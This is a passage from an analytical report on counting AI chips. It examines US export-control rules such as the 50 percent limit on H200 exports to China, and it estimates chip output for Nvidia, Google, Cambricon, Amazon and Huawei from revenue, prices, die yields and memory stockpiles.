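| Board with a controlled GPU but no CPU | Computer part (8473.30) | Assembly (4A090) |
| Server without processors | Computer part (8473.30) | Not covered |
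| Motherboard with an ordinary CPU | Processing unit (8471.50) | Not covered |
| NVL72 compute tray | Processing unit (8471.50) | Computer or assembly (4A090) |

Customs law and export law differ most in how they treat a board with a controlled GPU and a motherboard with an ordinary CPU. Customs law counts only the motherboard as a processing unit, while export law requires an AI export licence only for the GPU board. The export-control approach is better for counting AI capacity because it identifies the component that provides the capacity. However, it requires knowing the chip's specifications, whereas a customs officer can often see whether a server has a processor.

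US export controls have treated memory already joined to a logic die differently from loose memory, so anyone counting memory stacks needs to state which of the two the count includes.

Dies are harder to control than finished chips because a foundry may not know what a die will become. Its customer could put one die in a modest product, or have a packaging plant in another country combine two with memory to make a powerful AI chip. Under the US foundry rule of January 2025, officials presume that an advanced logic die is for a controlled chip unless the companies involved show otherwise. Huawei's use of TSMC dies in its 910C shows the danger of relying on what a customer says about a die.

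Under Rule 2(a), customs officials classify a die in the state in which it reaches them, whereas the foundry rule depends on what the die could become. Counting every die initially covered by the presumption would overstate the number of AI dies, since some would go into permitted products. If a foundry made 1,000 such dies and its customers later showed that 600 were for ordinary processors, only 400 would remain as possible AI dies.

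### The 50 percent limit on exports to China

Until January 2026, the US government generally refused licences to export advanced AI chips to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective on 15 January, replaced this presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions, but Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, does not.

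The bandwidth limit covers memory inside the package and elsewhere on the board, so a designer can't get under it simply by moving some memory out of the package.

The rule also limits the quantity shipped to China and Macau. The binding text compares aggregate total processing performance (TPP), while the introduction describes the limit in terms of products, with shipments of a product to China and Macau capped at 50 percent of shipments of that product to customers for use in the United States. Applicants must also report the number of units shipped in the United States and the product's TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption.

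For a single product, counting chips and counting TPP give the same limit. An H200, like an H100, has a TPP of 15,832. If American customers have received 1 million H200s, their total is 15.8 billion TPP. The limit for China and Macau is half that, 7.9 billion TPP, which equals 500,000 H200s.

The two methods can give different limits if an applicant combines different products. Suppose a company has shipped 100,000 H200s and no H20s in the United States. If the limit is half the total TPP, the company can export 792 million TPP, enough for about 334,000 H20s at 2,368 TPP each. If each product has its own limit, the company can export 50,000 H200s and no H20s. The text supports the second reading, because it requires a comparison of "the same advanced computing commodities" and identifies each commodity by its specifications. Under that reading, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China would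 have a limit of zero, because none were shipped in the United States.

#### Chips inside servers

The rule has no explicit instruction for counting chips inside servers. Aggregate TPP covers "advanced-node integrated circuits", so the natural reading is to count the chips in a server but not the server itself. An eight-GPU H200 server would then add 126,656 TPP to the total, the same as eight H200s on separate cards.

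Counting each server as one unit could defeat the purpose of the limit. Suppose American customers have received 160,000 H200s, with 80,000 on separate cards and 80,000 in 10,000 eight-GPU servers, and the exporter sends only eight-GPU servers to China.

| What the limit counts | American total | Limit for China and Macau | H200s exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of the chips | 2.53 billion TPP | 1.27 billion TPP, or 10,000 servers | 80,000 |
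| Cards and servers as single units | 90,000 units | 45,000 servers | 360,000 |

Under the second method, China could receive more than twice as many H200s as the United States without exceeding the limit. The TPP wording prevents this as long as the applicant includes every chip in every server. The rule would be clearer still with an explicit requirement to include them all, since applicants also have to give a number of "units".

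#### Which American shipments count

The American total is harder to establish than the number of exports, because a chip may pass through several firms on its way to a data centre. If three firms each report shipping the same chip to an American customer, it counts three times and raises the limit by one and a half chips instead of half a chip. The words "for end-use in the United States" suggest counting a chip only when it reaches its final user, but the rule gives applicants no method for tracing it there.

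Racks assembled abroad create the opposite risk. A chip that travels from Taiwan through Mexico to a data centre in Texas should count towards the American total, even if Nvidia invoiced a Taiwanese contractor. Leaving out such chips would make the limit too low.

The American total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. If American customers have received 1 million H200s in total but only 50,000 in the past year, the limit is 500,000. A limit based only on the past year would be 25,000. The cumulative rule allows an exporter to send large quantities of an older chip to China after most American buyers have moved on to a newer one. The total is also based on shipments instead of installed stock, so chips that have since failed still increase the limit.

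It is less clear how the limit works when several companies export the same chip. The text refers to the TPP "exported to China or Macau" without restricting this to the applicant's own exports, so all exporters appear to share one limit. But a server company may not know how many H200s Nvidia and other server companies have already sent. If five companies each calculated a limit of 500,000, they could export 2.5 million in total. Only an authority that sees all the applications can prevent this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could do so because it issues the licences.

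#### What the laboratory checks

An independent American laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory confirms that the chips' performance, bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. It can test a representative sample, and the rule doesn't require it to verify the quantity. The applicant supplies the numbers, although BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certification.

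The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for applications to ship the same chips to China or Macau from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere. Shipments under the policy therefore have to pass through the United States, even if the chips were packaged in Taiwan. This makes the United States a convenient place to count them, and officials could ask the laboratory to record the quantity and serial numbers while it has the shipment.

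The applicant must also show that the exports won't delay American customers' orders or divert foundry capacity from chips made for those customers, and must describe the recipient's security and how it checks remote users. So meeting the 50 percent limit doesn't entitle a company to a licence. Nvidia's February 2026 licence covered "small amounts" of H200s, which was probably a much tighter constraint than the 50 percent limit.

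### A fixed cap in processing performance

A year earlier, the US government had planned a fixed quota that did not depend on how much hardware American customers bought. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped many countries at 790 million TPP each. Dividing that by the H100's TPP gives 49,900 chips, which is why the cap is commonly described as about 50,000 H100s.

The number of chips within the cap depends heavily on the model.

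| Chip | TPP | Chips within 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 333,600 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 14,600 |

A country that filled its quota with GB200 NVL72 racks, at about 2.85 million TPP each, could have bought 277 of them. Waiting for a faster chip would not have given it more computing capacity, as measured in TPP. Under the 50 percent limit, by contrast, an exporter can send more capacity to China if American customers have bought more of the same product. In the example with 1 million H200s, the limit is 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the 2025 cap.

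An absolute cap is easier to administer in one respect, because officials need to know only what a country has received and don't need a reliable count of American shipments. But it makes the choice of performance measure more important. A B300 uses 50 percent more of the quota than a B200, so a buyer who wanted chips for 8-bit work would get a third fewer B300s than B200s, for little or no gain in speed.

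The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, shortly before companies would have had to comply, so the cap never restricted any country's purchases.

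## Estimating chip numbers from company revenue

The 50 percent limit on exports to China depends on how many chips American customers have bought, but chip companies rarely publish unit sales. They do publish their revenue, and a researcher who knows roughly what a chip costs can convert revenue into a number of chips:

units = compute revenue × hardware share × share of the model ÷ average price per chip

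Compute revenue is the company's revenue from computing products, excluding networking equipment. The hardware share is the share of compute revenue left after excluding software and cloud services. The model's share is the share of hardware revenue that comes from one type of chip. The average price is the seller's revenue per chip, including revenue from any other parts that it sells with the chip and records as compute.

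### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

Epoch AI applies this method to every Nvidia fiscal quarter since early 2022. In the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $51 billion. Compute brought in about $43 billion of this, and switches, cables and other networking products brought in the rest. (Epoch AI gives compute revenue of $111 billion for the nine months to October, and the first two quarters account for about $68 billion.)

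Software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes a hardware share of 95 to 99 percent.

Dividing the revenue between chip models takes more judgement. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by chip, but its executives often comment on them. They said the B300 made up two thirds of Blackwell revenue in this quarter. Epoch AI's unit figures imply that Blackwell brought in about 95 percent of hardware revenue and the older Hopper chips brought in the rest.

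| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute revenue | | $43.0 billion |
| Hardware | 97 percent of compute | $41.7 billion |
| Blackwell | 95 percent of hardware | $39.6 billion |
| B300 | Two thirds of Blackwell | $26.4 billion |
| Number of B300s | $43,000 each | 614,000 |

Epoch AI's figure for the quarter is about 630,000. It is close to the table's figure because the table uses Epoch AI's assumptions, so the match confirms the arithmetic but not the price.

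The published dataset uses calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over its days. The last calendar quarter in the series may be only partly covered, which can be mistaken for a fall in sales. The January 2026 version of the table shows 541,000 B300s for July to September 2025 and 180,000 for the following quarter, but the second figure covers only the 26 days to the end of Nvidia's fiscal quarter. The table marks it as incomplete.

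### Price ranges and uncertainty

Nvidia has no public price list for its current chips, so Epoch AI collects prices from press reports, analysts and executives' remarks. It then chooses a price range for each chip.

| Chip | Price range |
|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
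| B200 in GB200 systems | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 in GB300 systems | $38,000–49,000 |

Sources disagree about the price of Nvidia's B200. SemiAnalysis put a GB200 rack at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Epoch AI estimated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 if Nvidia's gross margin is 75 to 80 percent. Epoch AI gives the rack prices more weight, reduces them to allow for networking, and describes the width of its final range as "somewhat unprincipled".

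For the B300 it adds 10 to 20 percent. The main difference in cost is about 100 gigabytes of additional memory. At $15 per gigabyte, this memory costs Nvidia $1,500, which adds $6,000 to the price at a 75 percent margin.

Epoch AI carries these ranges through the calculation with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and the range that contains the central 90 percent of results is the confidence interval. For the B300 in July to September 2025, the interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips.

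Price causes most of this uncertainty. In the worked example, revenue of $26.4 billion would mean 695,000 chips at $38,000 each but only 539,000 at $49,000. An assumed price that is 10 percent too high in one quarter will probably be too high in every quarter, so adding several quarters together doesn't cancel the error.

Errors in how revenue is split between models with similar prices matter much less for the total. If the B300 made up 60 percent of Blackwell revenue instead of two thirds, the example would have 61,000 fewer B300s but 71,000 more B200s, so the Blackwell total would rise by only 1 percent. The split matters more when prices differ widely. One percent of the quarter's hardware revenue, $417 million, would represent about 9,700 B300s or 35,000 H20s, and the B300s would have almost five times the combined computing capacity of the H20s.

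### Chips, boards and racks

The same chip brings in more revenue when its maker sells it as part of a larger product. In a 2023 bill of materials for an eight-GPU H100 server, SemiAnalysis put the GPUs at $195,000 and the full server at about $270,000, which is 38 percent more for the same computing capacity.

A change in what a company sells can distort an estimate of chip numbers based on its revenue. For example, a hypothetical company sells 100,000 chips a year for three years. It starts with loose chips, then moves to complete trays that cost 38 percent more per chip, but a researcher assumes a price of $30,000 per chip throughout.

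| What the company sells | Compute revenue | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 loose chips | $3.00 billion | 100,000 |
| 50,000 loose chips and 50,000 in trays | $3.57 billion | 119,000 |
| 100,000 chips in trays | $4.14 billion | 138,000 |

The researcher would report growth of 38 percent although output had not changed. Using the tray price throughout would instead undercount the first year's chips, at 72,000. If the company recorded a third of the additional revenue as networking, the estimate for the last year would fall to about 125,000, still a quarter too high.

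For Nvidia's H100, the distortion was probably small, because other companies such as Dell and Supermicro built most of the servers. Servers built by Nvidia brought in an estimated 20 percent of its data-centre revenue, according to a 2023 report. If those servers sold for 38 percent more than the GPUs in them, every $100 of revenue would include $20 from servers, of which about $5.50 paid for other parts. Ignoring those parts would overstate the number of chips by about 6 percent, or less if some of them counted as networking.

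The effect may be larger for Blackwell because most of these chips go into NVL72 racks. A rack costs roughly $40,000 to $50,000 per GPU, compared with $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200 on its own. Part of the difference covers the links between GPUs, which Nvidia records as networking revenue. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), networking revenue almost doubled in a year to $7.3 billion in the quarter to July 2025. This was 18 percent of data-centre revenue, which Epoch AI treats as a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack's price because networking revenue also includes equipment outside the racks.

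Using total data-centre revenue instead of compute revenue, a much simpler mistake, would have raised the estimate for the quarter to October 2025 by 19 percent.

According to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026), Nvidia began dividing its data-centre revenue into sales to "Hyperscale" customers (the largest cloud companies) and sales to "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise" in the quarter ending in April 2026. These categories can't replace the split between compute and networking, because both groups buy networking equipment. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Assuming a compute share of 85 percent instead of 80 percent would add $5.4 billion to estimated compute revenue, or about 125,000 chips at $43,000 each.

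The price of a Rubin package is also unknown. The Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in that quarter, its first of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That revenue would equal about 400,000 packages at $50,000 each or 286,000 at $70,000. The platform also includes CPUs and network switches, so the number could be lower at either price.

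### Checking the estimates against Nvidia's figures

Jensen Huang's October 2025 slide on shipments excluding China gave outsiders a rare chance to test the model. The comparison below converts the slide's 6 million Blackwell dies to 3 million packages, at two dies per package.

| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.30 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
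| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but the model still underestimates computing capacity by about 7 percent because each Blackwell package counts as about 2.5 H100e.

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but probably not the Blackwell one. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million packages amounts to about 5.1 million dies, and the chief executive of a listed company would be unlikely to round that up to 6 million.

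One possible explanation is that Epoch AI's Blackwell prices are too high. Its estimates imply Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion, or $39,000 per chip. For the same revenue to cover 3 million chips, the average price would have to be about $33,000, which is at the bottom of the range for the B200 and well below the range for the B300. Sales of cheaper versions outside the GB200 and GB300 systems could have lowered the average.

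The model's estimate of Hopper revenue, about $126 billion, may also be too high, since Huang gave a figure of $100 billion. Moving $18 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would raise the Blackwell estimate to 3 million chips and lower the Hopper estimate to about 3.7 million, close to both disclosures. But Nvidia's comments on the split in 2025 were fairly specific, so an error that large seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

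The Hopper comparison is also not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in January 2026 the group found a bug that had made its 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended. Correcting it would have pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's disclosure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. This was a reasonable use of the disclosure, but it means the disclosure can't also confirm Epoch AI's model.

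Rack production provides a rough check that doesn't depend on price. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company was producing about 1,000 racks a week. At 72 GPU packages per rack, that would be 936,000 packages over 13 weeks. Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate for the quarter to October is about 970,000. Kress expected production to accelerate, and some Blackwell chips are not sold in racks, so the true number may well have been higher than either figure.

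### Google's chips in Broadcom's accounts

If a company doesn't report AI chip revenue separately, the formula also requires an estimate of that revenue. AMD, for example, reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from its server CPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct made up between 40 and 53 percent of AMD's $4.34 billion data-centre revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Even if chip prices were known exactly, the higher share would mean about a third more chips than the lower one.

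Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders their production from TSMC. Because Google does not sell TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs, Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue to estimate what Google spends on them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom AI chips made up about 65 percent of this, or $13 billion, and Google probably accounted for about 90 percent of that, or roughly $12 billion.

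The price has to come from a cost model. Epoch AI adds up the costs of the logic die, HBM, advanced packaging, and a group of other items such as the circuit board and testing. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 60 percent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins from 50 to 65 percent plausible, so a TPU v6e, which costs about $1,750 to make, would sell for between $3,500 and $5,000. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on this model, it would have received 3.4 million chips at the lower price or 2.4 million at the higher one.

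Outside estimates support most of Epoch AI's TPU prices, but they disagree about the v7, the newest model in the analysis. Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000, which matches a figure reported by The Information, but a semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50 percent more chips.

Google's product mix is also uncertain, and it affects estimates of computing capacity more than estimates of chip numbers. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its TPU model to assume faster switches to new generations and slightly lower margins for Broadcom. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent but their total computing capacity by 36 percent, because more of them were assumed to be powerful recent models. Estimating Google's capacity therefore requires good information about when production switched from one generation to the next.

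### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon is an easier case because its annual report gives unit figures. The company produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. The sales figure includes small embedded chips, which Epoch AI has to subtract to count the Siyuan 590.

Epoch AI uses revenue to separate small chips from Siyuan 590s in the 2025 total. The small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, and Epoch AI attributes 13,901 units to them, for an average price of about 471 yuan. In 2025 their revenue was 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that makes about 7,200 small chips and leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

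The weakest step is estimating the number of small chips in 2024. Cambricon's growth rates imply that it made 25,042 units of all kinds that year and sold 38,943. Epoch AI treats everything Cambricon made as Siyuan 590s and the difference as small chips, although some of the units sold could have been older products from stock. Analysts' independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s sold support the result, as do reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000, which are consistent with the 79 percent of revenue that came from Cambricon's largest customer. An error here would have little effect on the 2025 estimate. Even with twice as many small chips, Cambricon would have sold about 103,000 Siyuan 590s.

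Assuming a constant price can also cause errors, and Cambricon's unit figures make it possible to measure them. Dividing data-centre chip revenue by units gives an average of 46,560 yuan per Siyuan 590 in 2024 and 58,760 yuan in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that the 2024 price was lower because ByteDance had received a large discount as an early buyer. Applying the 2024 price to the 2025 revenue of 6.48 billion yuan would have given about 139,000 chips, an overestimate of 26 percent.

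### Why the Trainium2 estimate was too high

Dividing revenue by price doesn't work for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon keeps them in its own data centres and rents out their computing power, so a chip brings in revenue every quarter that it has a customer. (Epoch AI doesn't use the formula for Huawei either, and relies on analysts' unit estimates.)

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) instead estimates the number of Trainium2 chips from data centres. It uses satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two campuses serving the AI company Anthropic held about 1.3 million of the chips. Assuming that this was about half of all Trainium2s, it gives a plausible range of 2 to 3 million and a central estimate of 2.5 million.

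In February 2026 Amazon said that more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean either delivered or already running. The following month Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million, and it suggests an error margin of about 10 percent for the end of 2025.

Most of the error in the original estimate came from assuming that the two campuses held half of the chips. Epoch AI now estimates that they held about 1.03 million at the end of 2025, or 74 percent of the total. Using the lower share inflated the original estimate by about 40 percent, and using a higher count of chips at the campuses inflated it by another 25 percent.

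There were signs of this at the time. Amazon's rental revenue from Trainium2 grew by 150 percent in the quarter after the campuses began operating, which You and colleagues took as evidence that the two sites held more than half of the rented chips. They also cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s for 2025 but thought it was too low. Epoch AI's revised figure for that year is 1.1 million.

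Better data about the campuses would not have fully solved the problem. With updated assumptions, the same method gives a central estimate of 1.9 million and a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range.

The revision removed about 740,000 H100e, or roughly 5 percent of the world total that Epoch AI first published. Versions of the dataset from before 23 March 2026 contain the higher Trainium2 figures. In a note to the January table, Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

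### Counting revenue once

Several companies can earn revenue from the same chip. Suppose a designer sells eight H100s to a server maker for $195,000. The server maker sells the finished server to a reseller for $270,000, and the reseller sells it to a data centre for $290,000. Together the three companies report revenue of $755,000, although the data centre has spent only $290,000. Dividing the combined revenue by the designer's price of about $24,400 per chip gives 31 chips instead of eight.

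Estimates are safest when they use revenue from a single stage of the supply chain. The chip designer's revenue is usually best, because it includes the fewest other parts and a few companies design most AI chips. Server makers' revenue can serve as a check, but adding it to Nvidia's would count the same GPUs twice. Like shipment figures, the designer's revenue doesn't reliably show where the chips end up.

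With custom chips, it can be unclear which company is the designer. Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip help Amazon with Trainium. Epoch AI attributes the components to Google and Amazon, so each chip belongs to only one company in its data. Adding Broadcom's custom chips to Google's TPUs would count most of them twice. Google's purchases will also no longer cover all TPU output, because Broadcom plans to sell TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic.

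Double counting can also occur within one company's accounts. Nvidia sells GPUs to cloud companies, rents some of them back, and offers their computing power to its own customers. It reports both the original sale and the later cloud revenue under compute, but only the sale adds chips to the world's stock. Epoch AI avoids counting those GPUs again by using the hardware share to exclude cloud revenue.

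## Estimating chip output from dies, memory and serial numbers

Huawei doesn't publish sales figures for its Ascend AI chips, so outsiders can't work out their number from revenue. Analysts count components instead. Each chip needs a fixed number of logic dies and memory stacks, plus a place on a packaging line, and whichever runs out first limits output:

packages started = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per package), (good stacks ÷ stacks per package) and (packaging capacity)

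chips finished = packages started × packaging yield

Suppose a company has 1,000 good dies, 3,200 memory stacks and packaging lines that can handle 600 packages a year. Each package takes two dies and eight stacks. The dies are enough for 500 packages and the stacks for 400, so the company can start 400. If 80 percent survive packaging, it finishes 320 chips. Buying more dies would not increase output, because 200 are already left over.

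The result is an upper limit, and actual output may be lower if orders are weak or the company saves parts for a later model. The calculation works for only one model at a time because memory for one chip may not fit another.

### How die size affects yield

A simple formula estimates the share of dies that work:

Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the die area in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If defects land on the wafer at random, Y is the probability that a die has no fatal defects.

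The brokerage Mizuho Securities estimated a yield of about 30 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). If this refers to the chip's logic dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres each, the formula gives the defect density:

D = −ln(0.30) ÷ 6.65 = 0.181 defects per square centimetre

At the same defect density, a 400-square-millimetre die like those in the newer Ascend 950 would have a yield of exp(−4.00 × 0.181), or 48 percent.

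In a more pessimistic example, Epoch AI supposes that 70 percent of Huawei's small smartphone dies work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre.

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 51% | 67% |
| 0.181 | 30% | 48% |
| 0.260 | 18% | 35% |

More dies also fit on a wafer when they are smaller. Ignoring wasted space at the edges, a 300-millimetre wafer holds 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones. At 0.181 defects per square centimetre, about 32 of the larger dies would work, compared with 86 of the smaller ones. Huawei would get 2.7 times as many working dies from each wafer by making them 40 percent smaller, which is probably why it shrank them.

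The formula tends to underestimate how many large dies are usable. Defects often cluster, which leaves more dies without any, and a designer can sometimes switch off a faulty part of a die and still sell the die.

Mizuho's 30 percent figure also covers only fabrication, and chips can fail at later stages too. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from a Washington think tank, cites industry sources who said that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. Press reports may call either figure "the yield". Each 910C uses two dies, so two million working dies would produce 750,000 finished chips at a packaging yield of 75 percent. Applying Mizuho's 30 percent instead would give 300,000, because it would subtract fabrication losses from dies that had already passed their tests.

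### Huawei's stockpiles

Huawei obtained large numbers of Ascend dies from TSMC through shell companies, in violation of US export controls. CSIS cites government officials who put the number at more than 2 million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts it at more than 2.9 million.

Chinese companies also stockpiled HBM before US controls on it took full effect at the end of 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million.

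The Ascend 910B has one logic die and 64 gigabytes of memory, and the 910C has two dies and 128 gigabytes. Most of the stockpiled memory stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, so a 910B needs four and a 910C needs eight. The table shows how many chips each stockpile could support if Huawei made only one model, using Epoch AI's assumption that 80 percent of packages survive.

| Stockpile | 910Cs started | 910Cs finished | 910Bs finished |
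|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million TSMC dies | 1.00 million | 0.80 million | 1.60 million |
| 2.9 million TSMC dies | 1.45 million | 1.16 million | 2.32 million |
| 11.4 million memory stacks | 1.43 million | 1.14 million | 2.28 million |
| 13 million memory stacks | 1.63 million | 1.30 million | 2.60 million |

Patel and colleagues say the 13 million stacks are enough for Huawei to start packaging 1.6 million 910Cs. This estimate leaves out packaging losses. It also assumes Huawei got all the memory, although other Chinese companies bought some. Epoch AI assumes 80 percent went to Huawei. With both corrections, the ceiling falls to 1.04 million.

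The limiting component depends on which estimates are right. With 2.9 million TSMC dies, Huawei would run out of dies before it used all 13 million memory stacks, but if it had only the 11.4 million stacks from Samsung, it would run out of memory slightly sooner than dies. Dies from SMIC, China's leading foundry, make a memory shortage much more likely. An extra 350,000 good dies would use up all 13 million stacks, and Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make far more than that in 2025. They concluded that memory, not logic, was limiting Huawei's production.

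Public estimates cover Huawei's packaging capacity in less detail. Epoch AI assumes in its forecasts that memory will remain the limit on output, and notes that the forecasts would still be upper bounds if packaging or logic dies ran short first.

### Fabricated in one year, finished in another

A die bank lets a company finish chips long after a foundry has made the silicon. Suppose a foreign foundry makes 1,000 dies in one year and then stops. The buyer packages 400 of them that year and 600 the next, using two dies per chip and losing none. The buyer's output rises from 200 chips to 300, while fabrication falls from 1,000 dies to zero.

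According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC made Huawei's dies in Taiwan in 2023 and 2024. Huawei turned them into finished chips in 2024 and 2025. Many chips that count as Chinese output under a final-assembly rule therefore contain dies fabricated in Taiwan. The number of chips finished in 2025 is also a poor guide to how many China could make in 2027, after the stockpiled dies run out.

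The die bank may have been large enough to supply all of Huawei's output in both years. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's 2024 output at 450,000 910Bs and about 50,000 910Cs, which together contain 550,000 dies. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimates 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, which contain 1.46 million dies. If 20 percent of dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million over the two years, fewer than the 2.9 million TSMC reportedly made.

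Patel and colleagues say that Huawei used dies from both SMIC and TSMC, but we can't tell from the finished total how many came from each. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies. He points out that the Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, which could be a sign that Chinese fabs struggle to make dies as powerful as TSMC's.

### Four times as many chips in the same year

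Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000 chips. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. He told a House subcommittee that China could produce at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Zafar in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The hearing was scheduled for 12 June 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025).

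Most other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI cites figures from Bloomberg and Bernstein, TechNode reports one from Mizuho, and TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, cites one from the Wall Street Journal.

| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | Not specified |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 | 910C only |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs |
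| Mizuho | 700,000 | 910A, 910B and 910C |
| Wall Street Journal | More than 800,000 | 910B and 910C |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |

SemiAnalysis' estimate is 15 percent higher than Bernstein's in chips but 39 percent higher in dies, at 1.46 million compared with 1.05 million. The gap in memory stacks is also 39 percent, because both models use four stacks per die. Bloomberg's figure is fairly close to Bernstein's, excluding the 910Bs.

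Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, the 605,000 additional chips in SemiAnalysis' estimate could all contain foreign parts, and both figures could be correct.

A strict version of this explanation seems unlikely, though. China made very little HBM in 2025, and even at the start of 2026 its largest memory maker, CXMT, was making too little for hundreds of thousands of Ascends. Probably far fewer than 200,000 HBM-based chips had both Chinese logic and Chinese memory. The figure is more plausible as a count of chips with SMIC dies and memory from any country.

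The component data are consistent with this looser definition. If TSMC supplied only 2 million dies, the lower of the two estimates, SMIC would have had to supply the other 500,000 that Huawei needed in 2024 and 2025. At two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 80 percent, SMIC's dies would make about 200,000 910Cs. The match with Kessler's figure may be a coincidence, because a slightly larger die bank or a higher packaging yield would change the result considerably.

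Differences in scope can't explain the whole disagreement, because Kessler was describing what China could produce. Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure, arguing that SMIC could easily make more dies than that. They expected it to make 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025. That is almost 2.5 million dies if they were counting chips, or about 1.5 million if they were counting dies, the number McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis. Either total is several times the 500,000 dies needed for 200,000 finished 910Cs. Scope probably explains much of the gap, but nobody can say how much without knowing what share of the dies in the finished chips came from SMIC.

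Such figures are easy to mix up, as in McGuire's other comparisons. He describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published 805,000 three months earlier. He also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The closest figure in the SemiAnalysis report, 250,000 to 300,000, is a forecast for 2026 and covers only chips with Chinese-made HBM.

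### Huawei's memory in 2026

Epoch AI bases its 2026 forecast of 1.5 million Ascends on where Huawei can get memory.

| Source of memory | Model | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| New Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

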